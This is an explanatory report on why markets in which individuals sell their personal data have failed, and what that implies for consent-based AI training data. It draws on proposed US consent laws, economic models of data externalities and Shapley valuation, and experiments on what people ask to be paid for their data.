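# Why personal data markets have failed and what that means for consented AI training data

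## What a personal data market is, and why consented AI training seems to need one

In a personal data market, individuals sell or license data about them or made by them. For example, someone might sell a year of their location history to a research firm. A data broker's sale of the same history to an advertiser doesn't count, because the person whose location was tracked receives none of the money. Scholars and entrepreneurs have proposed personal data markets since the early 1990s, at first to protect privacy and later to give ordinary users a share of what internet companies earn.

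Generative AI has revived interest in personal data markets. Programs that produce text, images or sound are trained on enormous collections of existing material, which developers have often copied without asking anyone. If the law required consent, developers would need it from a very large number of strangers, and the obvious way to get it would be to pay them. So training AI with consent seems, at first sight, to require a personal data market.

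### What a person could sell, and what the law lets them refuse

By-product data is what people leave behind while doing something else, such as browsing histories, messages, locations and posts. Creative works are things people made for an audience, such as novels, songs and photographs. Commissioned data is what people produce for AI training when a developer or its contractor hires them, such as a doctor's model answers to medical questions. Posts fall into both of the first two categories, since a long forum answer is a by-product of someone passing the time and also, legally, a short written work.

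Copyright gives the author of an original work an exclusive right to copy it. Authors often sell or license that right, so the copyright in a novel or a song may belong to a publisher or a record label. Copyright does not cover bare facts, so nobody holds copyright in the list of places their phone has been. Privacy law gives rights to the person the data describe, whoever recorded them. That person can typically see the record, correct it and object to some uses, but seldom gets anything they could sell outright. *Markets and Privacy* (Laudon, 1993) traces the American version to a 1973 government advisory committee, which recognised that people have an interest in the records institutions keep about them but did not make them owners of those records.

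A single email can fall under both copyright and privacy law. The sender owns the copyright in the wording, the people it mentions may have privacy claims, and the email provider stores the copy. Commissioned data causes less trouble because a contract settles who may do what with it before anyone creates it.

In this report, consent means a person's agreement to a particular use of data about them or made by them. A licence is permission from whoever owns the rights in a work, usually for money. The difference matters at scale because consent has to come from each person, while one licence from a data holder can cover a whole catalogue. A data holder is a company or other body that already has many people's data or works, such as a platform, publisher or employer. Under an opt-in rule, a developer may use data only after the person agrees; under an opt-out rule, it may use the data unless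 the person objects. Transaction costs are the costs, apart from the price itself, of finding, informing, contracting with, verifying and paying the other party.

### Three decades of proposals

Laudon, a professor of information systems at New York University, began by observing that a market in personal information already existed. The three largest US credit agencies kept 400 million credit records, and by one estimate the 200 biggest information resellers owned another 600 million records on individuals. Institutions traded these records among themselves, and the people in them had almost no part in the trade.

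*Markets and privacy* (Laudon, 1996), published in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, proposed a single legal channel for trading personal data, called the National Information Market. A company could still use data for the purpose for which it had collected them, so a card issuer could check a customer's payment record before approving a purchase. To pass that record to anyone else, the company would have to sell it on the market, in a basket covering perhaps a thousand people. Everyone who chose to take part would have a numbered account and receive a share of each sale. There would be a fixed minimum share, and people could ask for more or withdraw entirely. Because most people would have no time to manage this, Laudon expected agents to take deposits of information, as banks take deposits of money, and sell it for a fee. He thought computers would keep the cost to pennies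 per transaction.

Laudon also predicted that the offers would be too low to attract many sellers, and that the rich would ask excessive prices or stay out. This did not worry him, because he wanted the price to discourage the use of personal data, much as a tax discourages pollution. A market in which most people declined to sell would still have served his purpose, but it would be a problem for an AI developer that needs data from millions of people.

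Fifteen years later the emphasis had moved from restraint to growth. In *Personal Data* (2011), prepared with the consultancy Bain & Company, the World Economic Forum called personal data a new asset class. It imagined that people would hold their data in an account, like money in a bank, where they could manage and exchange it, and that they would be better compensated for giving others access. The Forum defined personal data as what people volunteer, what companies observe them doing, and what companies infer from the rest. Inferred data doesn't fit the bank account comparison well. A credit score describes a person, but a company calculates it, so it is hard to say what the person would be depositing.

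The computer scientist Jaron Lanier argued in his 2013 book *Who Owns the Future?* that people should be paid for their data, and the law professor Eric Posner and the economist Glen Weyl took up the idea in *Radical Markets* (2018). Arrieta Ibarra, Goff and three colleagues, including Lanier and Weyl, applied it to AI in the paper *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (2018). They argued that companies treat data as capital, a by-product of consumption that is free to whoever collects it, and that people would supply more and better data if companies treated it as labour and paid for it. One of their reasons was that free services gather plenty of data on how people shop and chat but much less on how they work, because workers expect pay and their employers guard internal records.

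Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues blamed the missing market partly on monopsony, the power of a dominant buyer to hold prices down. They cited an experiment on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks, in which pay was varied at random and the amount of work people offered changed by a smaller proportion than the pay. They estimated an even weaker response in a Microsoft programme that rewards Bing searches with loyalty points. A buyer has little reason to raise the price when doing so brings in so little extra supply. They therefore wanted a data labour union to bargain for users and call strikes, along with more competition and new regulation.

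Their examples of data work ranged from letting a company read one's browsing data to correcting machine translations, paid labelling and online video. The range is so wide that a good argument for paying a skilled translator may not justify paying someone who can offer only a browsing history. Lanier has since argued for the broad version for generative AI under the name "data dignity", which Longreads explained in *There Is No A.I* (2023) as paying people for what they contribute to the web.

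### Who would have to agree

On 21 July 2025, U.S. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced one of the strictest consent rules yet proposed for AI training. The *AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act* (2025), S. 2367, would let individuals sue anyone who exploits their "covered data" without "express, prior consent". Covered data includes anything a company can reasonably link to a specific person, including location, browsing history and inferences. It also includes any copyrighted material that an individual generated, so the same rule would apply to by-product data and creative works.

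Under the bill, consent must be a clear, affirmative act, made in advance for the specific use. A company could not require it as a condition of service where the use goes beyond what the service reasonably needs, which rules out the easiest method, a clause in the terms that everybody accepts. To share the data with third parties, the company would have to name each of them in a notice separate from its terms, and a hyperlink would not be enough. Someone who sued and won could recover the greatest of actual losses, three times the profits, or $1,000, plus punitive damages and legal fees. A developer that trained on a million people's data without asking would owe at least $1 billion if all of them sued and won.

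A platform's bulk licence would not satisfy these terms, because each individual has to agree personally. An author who had sold a copyright to a publisher would apparently still need to agree, since the definition depends on who generated the work. Using an email about three people seems to require agreement from all three and the sender. Yet the bill sets no price and requires no payment. In *Hawley, Blumenthal Unveil Bipartisan Bill Empowering Working Americans to Sue Big Tech*, a statement published by the Office of Senator Josh Hawley, Blumenthal spoke of control and legal liability.

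The bill has not advanced since the day it was introduced, when the Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee, according to the legislative tracker Congress Docket's entry *AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act*. In November 2026, the Congressional Research Service's *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Copyright Law* (2026) still listed it among the proposals before the current Congress, and it will lapse when that Congress ends in January 2027. The committee has acted on other AI legislation. In April 2026 it unanimously passed another Hawley bill, on chatbots and children, according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026).

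Other proposals ask for much less, and Senator Marsha Blackburn's plan for a national AI law became one of them. *Blackburn Unveils National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published by her office, described a right for individuals to sue over training on their personal or copyrighted data without explicit consent. Three months later, her office's *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarised the creators' protection as a rule that unauthorised training on copyrighted works is not fair use, the exception in US copyright law that permits some copying without permission. A licence from the copyright owner would meet that rule, whether the owner is a novelist or a conglomerate.

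The table lists these plans alongside several bills from the law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026). None of these bills had passed either chamber by August 2026.

| Proposal | Rule on training | Whose agreement it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (S. 2367) | Express, prior consent for personal data and for individuals' copyrighted material | Each individual's |
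| Blackburn framework, December 2025 | Explicit consent for personal or copyrighted data | Each individual's |
| People-First Chatbot Act (H.R. 9619) | Ban on training with minors' chat logs; affirmative consent for adults' | Each adult user's |
| Senior Chatbot Protection Act (S. 5117) | Affirmative consent for training on user information | Each user's |
| Blackburn discussion draft, March 2026 | Unauthorised training on copyrighted works is not fair use | The copyright owner's, often a company |
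| Protect Working Musicians Act (H.R. 8894) | Musicians may bargain jointly with AI developers without breaking antitrust law | No new requirement; makes group deals easier |
| TRAIN Act and CLEAR Act | Developers must disclose copyrighted training material, on subpoena or by notice | Nobody's |

So not every proposal for consented training assumes individuals who set prices and trade. The first four rows do require each person's consent, but the two chatbot bills apply to companies that already have an account with every user and can ask on a screen. A rule based on copyright requires consent from individuals only where they own the rights. A publisher or label can often sign for commercial books and recorded music. Amateur photographs and forum posts usually belong to whoever made them, so the developer would need those individuals' consent unless the platform's terms already let it license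 what users upload.

The White House favours the less demanding end. Giella (2026) reported in *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions* that the White House's March 2026 framework left fair use to the courts and suggested that Congress consider voluntary licensing or collective licensing, in which one organisation negotiates for many rightsholders. The European Commission has proposed making it easier to train AI on personal data without consent.

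### When a sale happens

Whether any of these rules would produce a personal data market depends on a simple inequality. Let *v* be the value of one person's data to the buyer, *a* the price the person asks, and *c* the transaction cost. The person accepts only a price of at least *a*. The buyer, who also has to cover *c*, comes out ahead only if the price plus *c* is below *v*. A price that suits both exists only if

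*v* > *a* + *c*.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a browsing history is worth $5 to a developer and its owner would sell it for $3. The sale would create a gain of $2 for them to share. But if it costs $4 to find the owner, explain the use, check their identity and send the money, the sale does not happen, even though neither side is greedy or objects. The gain has to exceed the cost of arranging the sale. This is still true if the owner does some of the work, such as spending an evening on forms, because they will raise their price to make up for it.

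The buyer must also be unable to get the data, or a substitute, without dealing with that person. A developer will not pay $5 for posts, however useful, if it can copy them from the open web for a fraction of a cent. Nor will it pay that much for one person's history if another's would work as well.

American copyright law at present often lets developers train AI on published work without the author's permission. The Congressional Research Service describes a June 2025 ruling that Anthropic's copying of books to train its models was fair use, but that downloading pirated books to keep in a central library was not. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle that case. In the same month, another judge ruled for Meta but faulted the authors who sued for not developing evidence of harm to their market. Higher courts may decide differently, but under the reasoning in the Anthropic case, a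 developer can buy a printed book, scan it and train on it without buying a license from the author.

A consent law would close that route. It would not make anyone's data more valuable or lower their asking price, and rules as detailed as those in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would raise *c*. The threat of $1,000 in damages would not make a developer offer more than *v* for permission, because a developer that has not yet trained its model can leave that person's data out. If *v* is less than *a* + *c*, the developer will do without the data, look for people who ask less, or request it as a gift. Some people may well give it, which would allow consented training without a market.

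For the purposes of AI training, a personal data market has failed when no lasting, large-scale trade pays individuals for their data. By this standard, a pilot scheme that pays a few thousand people and then closes is a failure. So is a free email account offered in return for tracking, since the user never gets a price for the data and cannot sell it separately. The standard leaves out trade between companies, which has thrived throughout. The resellers Laudon described were in business before anyone proposed paying the people in their files, and some large rightsholders now license their catalogues to AI developers. Buyers of commissioned data do pay individuals, but as wages for work the buyers ordered. The market has failed for data that people produce as a by-product of other activities, and for the posts and works of people who have no publisher or label to sell for them.

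## What economic theory predicts about the price of one person's data

Both the value of a person's data to a buyer and the price that person asks depend on what other people have sold, which the condition *v* > *a* + *c* ignores. A woman who sells her genetic profile also reveals a good deal about her sister's, and a shopper's purchases help a company guess what people of the same age and income will buy. Economists call this effect of one person's disclosure on others a data externality.

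### How one sister's sale lowers the other's price

In *Too Much Data*, Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022) modelled a platform that buys data to predict something about each user, such as her risk of an illness. Suppose two users, Ana and Beth, are sisters, and the variance of the risk is 1. Before the platform buys any data, it can only guess that each sister has the average risk, so its expected squared error for each is 1. A sister's data show her true risk plus random noise, which also has variance 1. If the platform buys only Ana's data, its expected squared error about Ana falls from 1 to 1/2.

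The sisters' risks have a correlation *r*, which is 0 if the risks are unrelated and 1 if they always match. Ana's data also reduce the platform's error in guessing Beth's risk by *r*²/2. If both sisters sell, the platform can combine their data to reduce its error about each of them by 2/(4 − *r*²).

If Ana sells, Beth loses *r*²/2 of her privacy whatever she does. Selling her own data costs her only the rest:

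2/(4 − *r*²) − *r*²/2.

The platform makes take-it-or-leave-it offers, so it pays Beth only this difference, multiplied by the value she places on privacy. Suppose that value is $10 for each unit the error falls. If *r* is 0, her price is $5.00, which covers her whole loss. If *r* is 0.9, the error falls by 0.627 when both sell and by 0.405 when only Ana does, so Beth accepts $2.22. Her total loss is $6.27, and nobody compensates her for the other $4.05, which comes from Ana's sale.

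Beth's sale lowers Ana's price too. At a correlation of 0.9, the platform can buy both sisters' data for $4.44, less than the $5.00 it would have to pay for only one sister's.

Some of these sales do more harm than good. Suppose the information is worth $8 per unit to the platform, and the sisters value their privacy at $10 per unit. If their risks were unrelated, the platform would have to pay each sister $5 for data worth $4 to it, so it would rightly buy nothing. At a correlation of 0.9, it pays a total of $4.44 for both sisters' data, which is worth $10.03 to it. The sisters lose privacy they value at $12.54, so the three parties together are $2.51 worse off.

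Data externalities lower *a*, the asking price, which makes a sale more likely, so they do not easily explain why the market is missing. Acemoglu and colleagues also count free services as part of the price, so in their model a free email account in return for tracking is a sale. Externalities can explain why people get so little for their data, but the absence of a lasting cash trade needs another explanation, such as a low *v* or a high *c*.

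The sisters would do better if they could refuse together. If the platform offers each of them $3, each will sell if she expects the other to sell and refuse otherwise. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that the platform gets the outcome it prefers. If the sisters bargained together, they would want at least $6.27 each, almost three times what they accept separately.

The same method gives a price for any number of people. The table assumes that everyone values privacy at $10 per unit and that every pair of people has the same correlation.

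| People selling | Price each, *r* = 0.3 | Privacy loss each, *r* = 0.3 | Price each, *r* = 0.9 | Privacy loss each, *r* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5.00 | $5.00 | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| 2 | $4.67 | $5.12 | $2.22 | $6.27 |
| 10 | $3.67 | $5.51 | $0.36 | $8.28 |
| 1,000 | $2.89 | $5.88 | $0.09 | $9.08 |

With a correlation of 0.9, a thousand people receive about $93 in total for privacy they value at about $9,080. With a correlation of 0.3, the price falls by less than half and then levels off. So the price collapses only if other people's data predict a person closely. Other people's data may predict someone's taste in films that well, but they are less likely to predict what is in their private messages, which contain a lot that no stranger's messages would reveal.

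People who care most about privacy can lose the most, even if they never sell. In one of the paper's examples, ten people value their privacy at slightly less than their information is worth to the platform, and ten others value it more. The first ten always sell. If the second ten value privacy at five times the platform's gain, a correlation of only 0.1 between the groups is enough to make the whole market harmful.

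Competition between platforms doesn't reliably solve this. Users who split between two platforms reveal less about one another, which can raise prices, but they also lose the benefit of being on the same network. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest a trusted mediator that would collect everyone's data and remove from the sellers' data whatever helps predict people who refuse to sell. Beth could then protect herself completely by refusing, so she would sell only for the full $6.27. But people who refuse would still have to trust the mediator with their data.

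### Why a buyer of many people's data can pay each so little

In *The Economics of Social Data* (2020), Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan modelled an intermediary that buys information about consumers' tastes and sells it to a manufacturer, which uses it to set prices. A consumer who takes part helps the manufacturer charge her more, and the intermediary has to compensate her for that. In the model her payment is

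3/8 × (*G* with her data − *G* without her data),

where *G* is the share of the variation in what consumers would pay that the data explain. If everyone else's data explain nearly as much without hers, she receives almost nothing.

The intermediary can leave names on the data, so that the manufacturer can charge each person a different price, or remove them and sell only information about overall demand. Bergemann and colleagues prove that removing the names is more profitable for the intermediary when consumers are statistically alike. The manufacturer pays less for nameless data, but the intermediary saves even more on its payments to consumers, since one person's data hardly affects an average over a million people.

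As the number of consumers grows, the payment to each one shrinks towards zero. The total paid to all of them stays below a fixed ceiling, while the intermediary's profit grows in proportion to their number. If the ceiling were $1,000, a thousand consumers could receive at most $1 each, and a million at most a tenth of a cent each.

This result does not depend on consumers being easily led. Bergemann and colleagues also consider an intermediary that has to win people over one at a time, paying the first for her entire loss and later ones progressively less. The upper limit on total payments then grows with the logarithm of the number of people, so going from a thousand sellers to a million would still not double it.

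If the names stay on the data, payments do not fall to zero, because other people's data cannot reveal the part of each person's taste that is unique to her. Externalities can also be positive. Drivers who share their locations help other drivers avoid traffic, and patients who all misjudge a treatment's risks may learn from each other's data that they are wrong. In some such cases, consumers would gain from pooling their data but no intermediary could profit from arranging it, so the market trades too little data.

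Training a general language model is closer to the case of anonymous data, because the developer mostly wants patterns that many writers share. An assistant that learns one user's habits is closer to the case of identified data. The same reasoning seems to apply beyond privacy. An illustrator may fear that an image generator will take her commissions, but if it has already learned from thousands of similar artists, withholding her pictures will hardly protect her. She therefore has little reason to hold out for a high price, even if she stands to lose a lot.

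### What one more person's data adds

The buyer's side of the inequality also shrinks. Marginal value is what one more person's data adds to the buyer's result, given all the data the buyer already has. The simplest way to measure it is to train one model with the person's data and one without it, then compare them.

Suppose Dan, Eve and Finn supply medical records for a diagnostic program. Dan's and Eve's records contain the same information, so either set raises the program's accuracy by 10 percentage points and adding the other makes no further difference. Finn's records add 6 points regardless of which other records the developer has. Removing Dan's records doesn't reduce accuracy if Eve's remain, so his marginal value is zero, and so is hers. Finn's is 6 points. The three marginal values therefore add up to 6 points, although the three sets of records together raise accuracy by 16.

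Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, proposed a different measure, Data Shapley, based on the game theorist Lloyd Shapley's rule for dividing the proceeds of joint work. Imagine people adding their data one at a time, in every possible order. Each person's Shapley value is the average of

*V*(earlier data plus theirs) − *V*(earlier data),

where *V* is the score of a model trained on the data in question. Dan arrives before Eve in half of the orders and adds 10 points. In the other half he arrives after her and adds nothing. His Shapley value is therefore 5, Eve's is also 5 and Finn's is 6, which makes 16.

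Ghorbani and Zou show that, apart from a choice of scale, only this rule meets their three conditions for fairness. Under these conditions, data that never change the result get zero value, interchangeable data get equal values, and the value of a person's data for two tasks together is the sum of their values for each.

However, the market price of Dan's data can be lower than his fair share. A developer that already has Eve's records gains nothing from Dan's, so it has no reason to pay him for 5 points. If it has neither set, it can buy from whoever asks less. Data Shapley could help a court or a cooperative divide a sum that someone has already agreed to pay, but Dan can't use it to get a developer to pay.

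A person's data can also make a model worse. Ghorbani and Zou used records from UK Biobank, a large medical research database, to predict colon cancer. The records came from 22 health centres, and those from Nottingham had a clearly negative value, probably because age, the best single predictor overall, did not distinguish the Nottingham patients who developed the disease from those who did not.

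In another experiment, they trained a second program to estimate which of 2,000 new patients would be most useful to add. Predictions improved faster when they added the patients with the highest estimates first than when they added patients at random. A developer that can make such estimates has little reason to offer everyone a price. It can instead look for the people whose data it lacks, which is close to commissioning the data.

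For language models, the obstacle is the amount of computation. An exact Shapley value requires a score for every possible group of contributors, and 20 contributors already form more than a million groups. The survey *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) describes the calculation as NP-hard, meaning that no known method can do it efficiently for large numbers of contributors, and names this as the barrier to practical use. Researchers therefore estimate the values. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) averages over 64 random orders of contributors and trains small stand-in models instead of full-sized ones. *Fast-DataShapley* (2025) describes another shortcut, which is to count all further contributions as zero once they become negligible.

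In *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*, Tamine (2025) studied the stage of training in which a model learns which answers people prefer. Her method needs only one trained model for each source of data, rather than one for every combination of sources. But a source's value varied with which program she used to score the answers. Even a perfectly calculated share would therefore depend on someone's decision about what counts as a good answer.

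The result that matters most for individuals is a theorem by Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2026) in *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation*. Under certain conditions, one contributor's Shapley value shrinks roughly in proportion to log(*n*)/*n* as the number of contributors *n* grows. By their formula, going from a thousand contributors to a million divides each one's value by about 520. The value is larger for someone who supplies more data, or whose data differ from everyone else's in a way that improves the score. For a contributor whose data look like the average, the main part of the value, which the formula describes, is zero. The theorem assumes that the score depends on the mix of data and not on the amount, so it leaves out any benefit from having more data overall.

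Don Vaughn, head of product at Invisibly, a data broker that set out to pay consumers, called one person's marginal contribution "surprisingly low" in *Monetizing Your Personal Data*, published in Communications of the ACM. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2026) stress in *The Economics of AI Training Data* that the value of data depends on what the buyer already holds. They also found that only 7 of 24 major AI data deals paid the original creators.

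### The case for consumer ownership

Jones and Tonetti (2019), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, are much more hopeful about personal data markets. They start from the fact that data are nonrival, meaning that many people can use the same data at once. Any number of hospitals can train software on the same scan, so someone who sells a scan to one hospital can still sell it to all the others.

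*Consumers should own their data*, by Jones and Tonetti, models an economy in which every purchase generates data, and data make firms more productive. If firms own the data, which the paper describes as the usual default in the United States, each firm uses all of its own data but sells little to others, because it fears a rival will use the data to displace it. If consumers own the data, they have no such fear, and they weigh the income from each sale against the loss of privacy and sell to many firms.

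| Who controls the data | Share of data that other firms use | Welfare, compared with the best possible |
|---|---|---|
| An ideal planner | 56% | 100% |
| Consumers | 49% | Over 99% |
| Firms | 13% | 93% |
| Nobody may sell | 0% | 40% |

These figures come from an illustrative example, and Jones and Tonetti warn against reading them as estimates for the US economy. But the ranking is fairly robust within the model. When they varied the harm from lost privacy, the risk of displacement and the importance of data, consumer ownership usually came out ahead, and when it didn't, the gap was less than 1%.

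The payments do not make consumers richer. Firms know that their customers can sell the data from each purchase, so they raise prices enough to cancel out that income, by just under 5% in the main example. Consumers gain instead because firms with access to more data make more and better products. So even in the most favourable model, personal data markets mainly get data used widely and offer little extra income.

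Jones and Tonetti also note that a law letting people stop firms from selling their data could have much the same effect as a ban on sales. People would lose privacy by agreeing to a sale and receive nothing in return, so they would have a reason to refuse. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would require consent but not payment, so by this reasoning its effect would depend heavily on whether developers chose to pay.

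### The assumptions behind the disagreement

Jones and Tonetti's model uses a single representative consumer, whose loss of privacy depends on how much of their own data firms use, so one person's sale never harms another. If it did, consumers could own their data and still sell too much of them at too low a price, as they do in *Too Much Data*. The severity of this problem depends on how closely people's data are correlated and on whether some people care about privacy far more than others.

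The models also differ on who gains from a sale. Jones and Tonetti assume that data intermediaries compete until they make no profit, so consumers receive the full amount that firms will pay. Acemoglu and colleagues, like Bergemann and colleagues, assume that a single buyer sets the price, so people receive only the least they would accept. Jones and Tonetti also assume that consumers cannot commit to selling to only one firm. If they could, a firm might pay them for exclusive rights, and the hoarding would return.

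None of the three models includes the cost of arranging a sale. Because data is nonrival, a single permission could spread that cost across many buyers. Suppose 20 developers would each gain 50 cents from someone's data, the person wants $3 for all 20 uses, and each request for permission costs $4 to arrange. A single permission covering all 20 developers creates $10 of value at a cost of $7, so the sale is worthwhile. If each developer has to ask separately, no sale is worthwhile, because each request costs $4 and yields only 50 cents. Consent rules as detailed as those in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill push trade towards separate requests and away from the wide reuse that Jones and Tonetti's optimism depends on.

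The two sides disagree less than they seem to about the value of the data themselves. Jones and Tonetti cite image-recognition research in which each doubling of the training data cut the error rate by about 6%, and in most tests the gains showed little sign of running out. Large collections are therefore valuable, but at the same rate, adding one person's images to those of a million others would cut the error rate by less than 0.00001%. Jones and Tonetti guess that data account for at most about 5% of the economy. If a company with $1 billion in revenue paid out 5% of it for data, a million contributors would get $50 each and 100 million would get 50 cents each, before the cost of identity checks and bank transfers.

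### Telling the causes of a low price apart

A low price can accurately reflect low value, or it can hide a loss or a transfer from the seller to the buyer. These cases need different remedies.

| Why the price is low | Example | What could raise it |
|---|---|---|
| The data are of little use, even in bulk | Ten-year-old logs from a discontinued app | Nothing the sellers can do |
| The data are useful in bulk, but each person is replaceable | Dan's and Eve's identical records | Sellers refusing together |
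| Other people's sales have already revealed most of the information | Beth accepts $2.22 because Ana is selling | Sellers refusing together, or a mediator that removes the overlap |
| A powerful buyer keeps the gain | A platform pays $5 for data worth $10 to it | Competition for sellers, or joint bargaining |

If the data are useless, paying more for them would be a subsidy. If the buyer is powerful, a higher price would move money to the seller without stopping a worthwhile sale. If a sale has externalities, a price that covered the sellers' full losses might end the trade, which is sometimes the right outcome. For example, the two sisters would together demand $12.54 for information worth $10.03 to the platform.

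Theory alone cannot determine which of these cases applies to a given kind of data. That depends on how much people value their privacy, how well other people's data predict theirs, what the buyer gains and what a sale costs to arrange, all of which must be measured. Acemoglu and colleagues warn that neither market prices nor people's behaviour will reveal the value of privacy directly. Beth, who values hers at $10 per unit, accepts $2.22 because her sister is selling. A woman with no sister who values her privacy at only $4.44 per unit would also accept $2.22. A researcher who asked both women for their lowest price would get the same answer, although the sale fully compensates the second woman and leaves Beth $4.05 short.

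## Experiments on what people ask to be paid for their data

For about twenty years, researchers have been asking people the least money they would take to give up data or privacy they now have. They call this amount willingness to accept (WTA), and it is the *a* in the condition for a sale. Willingness to pay (WTP) is the most a person would pay to keep or gain privacy.

People who expect to haggle will start high, so getting an honest figure takes some care. Suppose Maria would sell her old posts for as little as $30. Under the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method, published in 1964, she writes down a price and a computer then draws an offer at random. She sells for the full offer if it is higher than her price and keeps her posts if it is lower. If she writes $50, she could miss a $40 offer, and if she writes $10, she could have to sell for $20, so her best answer is $30. A reverse second-price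 auction, in which the lowest bidder sells and receives the second-lowest bid, encourages honest bids for much the same reason.

### From five cents to $10,000

In *Your Browsing Behavior for a Big Mac*, Carrascal, Riederer and colleagues (2013) ran auctions of this sort with 168 people in Spain. Each participant installed a browser extension that, for two weeks, prompted them for bids while they were using a bank's website or a social network, so they didn't have to remember later what they had been doing. Once 20 people had bid on the same kind of item, the lowest bidder won.

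The median bid was €7 for an item of browsing history, then the price of a Big Mac meal, and €25 for facts about life offline, such as age, address and salary. Median bids were €15.50 for data on online financial dealings, €12 for social network data and €2 for searches. Quantity made no measurable difference, with a median of €5 both for one item, such as a single photo, and for ten.

The winners got far less than these medians. Forty people won at least one auction, with a median winning bid of 5 cents and a median payment of 45 cents. These amounts are low because each auction bought only from the one person in 20 who bid lowest. A buyer who wanted most people's data would have to pay much more. For an item of browsing history, a quarter of the participants typically bid €1 or less, half bid €7 or less, and three quarters bid €38 or less. A developer offering one price to 1,000 such people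 would pay €250 in total to get data from 250 of them, €3,500 to get it from 500, and €28,500 to get it from 750, so getting three times as much data would cost 114 times as much.

Winners received real payments and an email stating that the researchers would use their data for six months. The data was not actually used, and winners learned only after the study that no commercial use would follow.

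People ask much more for a whole archive. Collis, Moehring and colleagues (2022), in *Information Frictions and Heterogeneity in Valuations of Personal Data*, studied 4,149 American Facebook users, a sample built to resemble the country's internet users. They used the random-offer method to find the least each person would accept for everything in the account, including private messages and photos. The median was $750, or about $6 for each month of data. Answers bunched at both ends. A large group asked for less than $250, and about a quarter asked for $10,000 or more, which Collis and colleagues interpret as unwillingness to sell.

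The draw selected 18 people to upload their archives, and 14 did so and collected their money. This suggests that many of the low prices were sincere, although the sample is small and four people did not upload theirs.

The median asking price of $750 seems to be more than a buyer could afford. On Jones and Tonetti's upper guess, the billion-dollar company in the earlier example could pay each of its million contributors $50, but 61% of people in this sample wanted at least $400.

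### Selling privacy and buying it

The price people put on their data also depends on whether they have privacy to begin with. *What Is Privacy Worth?* (Acquisti, John and Loewenstein, 2013) showed this at a shopping mall near Pittsburgh, where 349 women took a short survey about spending in return for a gift card. The survey was a decoy, and the researchers were testing whether each woman would leave with an anonymous $10 card or a $12 card that linked her name to her purchases.

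Some women received the anonymous card and could swap it for the identified one, in effect selling their future purchase records for $2. Others received the identified card and could swap it for the anonymous one, which meant paying $2 for privacy. Two more groups chose between the cards, which the researchers described in a different order to each group.

| Starting position | Share who left with the anonymous $10 card |
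|---|---|
| Already held the anonymous card | 52.1% |
| Free choice, anonymous card described first | 42.2% |
| Free choice, identified card described first | 26.7% |
| Already held the identified card | 9.7% |

All these women could choose either card, and both held real money, so standard economic theory predicts the same split between the cards in every row. Inattention does not explain the differences, because 95.7% of a fifth group took the anonymous card when it was also worth more. The effect of card order is less certain, since it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

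People tend to ask more to give up something they have than they would pay to get it, which economists call the endowment effect. The best-supported explanation is loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than an equal gain is enjoyed. If privacy was worth $2 to every woman who left with the anonymous card and nothing to the rest, the women were willing to accept an average of $1.04 to give up privacy but willing to pay an average of only $0.19 to get it. The ratio is about 5.5, which Acquisti and colleagues compare with an average of 2.9 for ordinary private goods.

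*How Much Is Data Privacy Worth?* (Winegar and Sunstein, 2019) found an even wider gap in a survey of 2,416 Americans. The median respondent would pay $5 a month to keep their data private but would demand $80 to allow access to it. Respondents weren't actually selling their data, so they lost nothing by naming a high price, and some may have meant it as a protest. Shane Frederick, a marketing professor at Yale, suggested to Acquisti and his co-authors that sellers name high figures to show that their dignity is not for sale, while buyers name low ones because they resent having to pay for privacy.

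Hypothetical surveys are probably a better guide to which data people guard most closely than to how much money they would accept for it. *Comparing Hypothetical and Realistic Privacy Valuations* (Tan, Sharif and colleagues, 2018) found that people ranked types of data in much the same order however realistic the situation was. This gives some reason to trust another of Winegar and Sunstein's results, that people want more money when they have health rather than demographic data in mind.

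The endowment effect matters for consent laws because an opt-in rule gives everyone privacy by default, like the women who started with the anonymous card. A buyer offering those women $2 each would have obtained purchase records from 48% of them. Among the women who started without privacy and could have bought it for $2, the buyer would have kept the records of 90%. A law requiring consent before training therefore obliges developers to meet people's asking price and probably also raises that price.

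### Suggested prices, defaults and resale

Buyers can also lower the asking price by how they design the offer. Lin and Strulov-Shlain (2023), in *Choice Architecture, Privacy Valuations, and Selection Bias in Consumer Data*, recruited 5,028 American Facebook users and showed them a list of possible prices for their posts, likes, profile information, and friends and followers. Their answers could lead to an actual sale through a lottery. People shown prices from $0 to $50 asked for 37% to 53% less than people shown prices from $50 to $100, even though everyone could then enter their own figure. An opt-out default lowered asking prices by 14% to 22% compared with an opt-in default.

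The low list also led more people to name an extremely high figure or refuse to sell at any price (21.2%, compared with 15.5% for the high list). A buyer who opens with a small offer may therefore pay most sellers less but lose others altogether.

There is reason to be wary of some very low prices in recent work. *Data marketplaces can increase the willingness to share social media data* (Alizadeh and Gilardi, 2025) reports two experiments of 1,250 people on selling data from X, formerly Twitter, through a marketplace that suggested prices between $0.25 and $2. In the two experiments, 67% and 62% of people were willing to sell. The suggested range may have kept the prices low, and nobody handed over any data.

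Most people have little idea what a buyer will do with their data later, and learning about it can change their minds. Wu (2025), in *Secondary Market Monetization and Willingness to Share Personal Data*, gave a 50-item personality questionnaire to 1,188 people, mostly students, from a Cornell University participant pool. They could then sell their scores, with their names attached, to other people in the study for between $0.01 and $2.99. Each person made four decisions under different conditions, and one decision, picked at random, was carried out with real payment and delivery of the scores.

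| Who would receive the scores | Share who refused every price |
|---|---|
| One person | 21% |
| 30 people | 29% |
| One person who could profit from the scores, with no mention of a third party | 37% |
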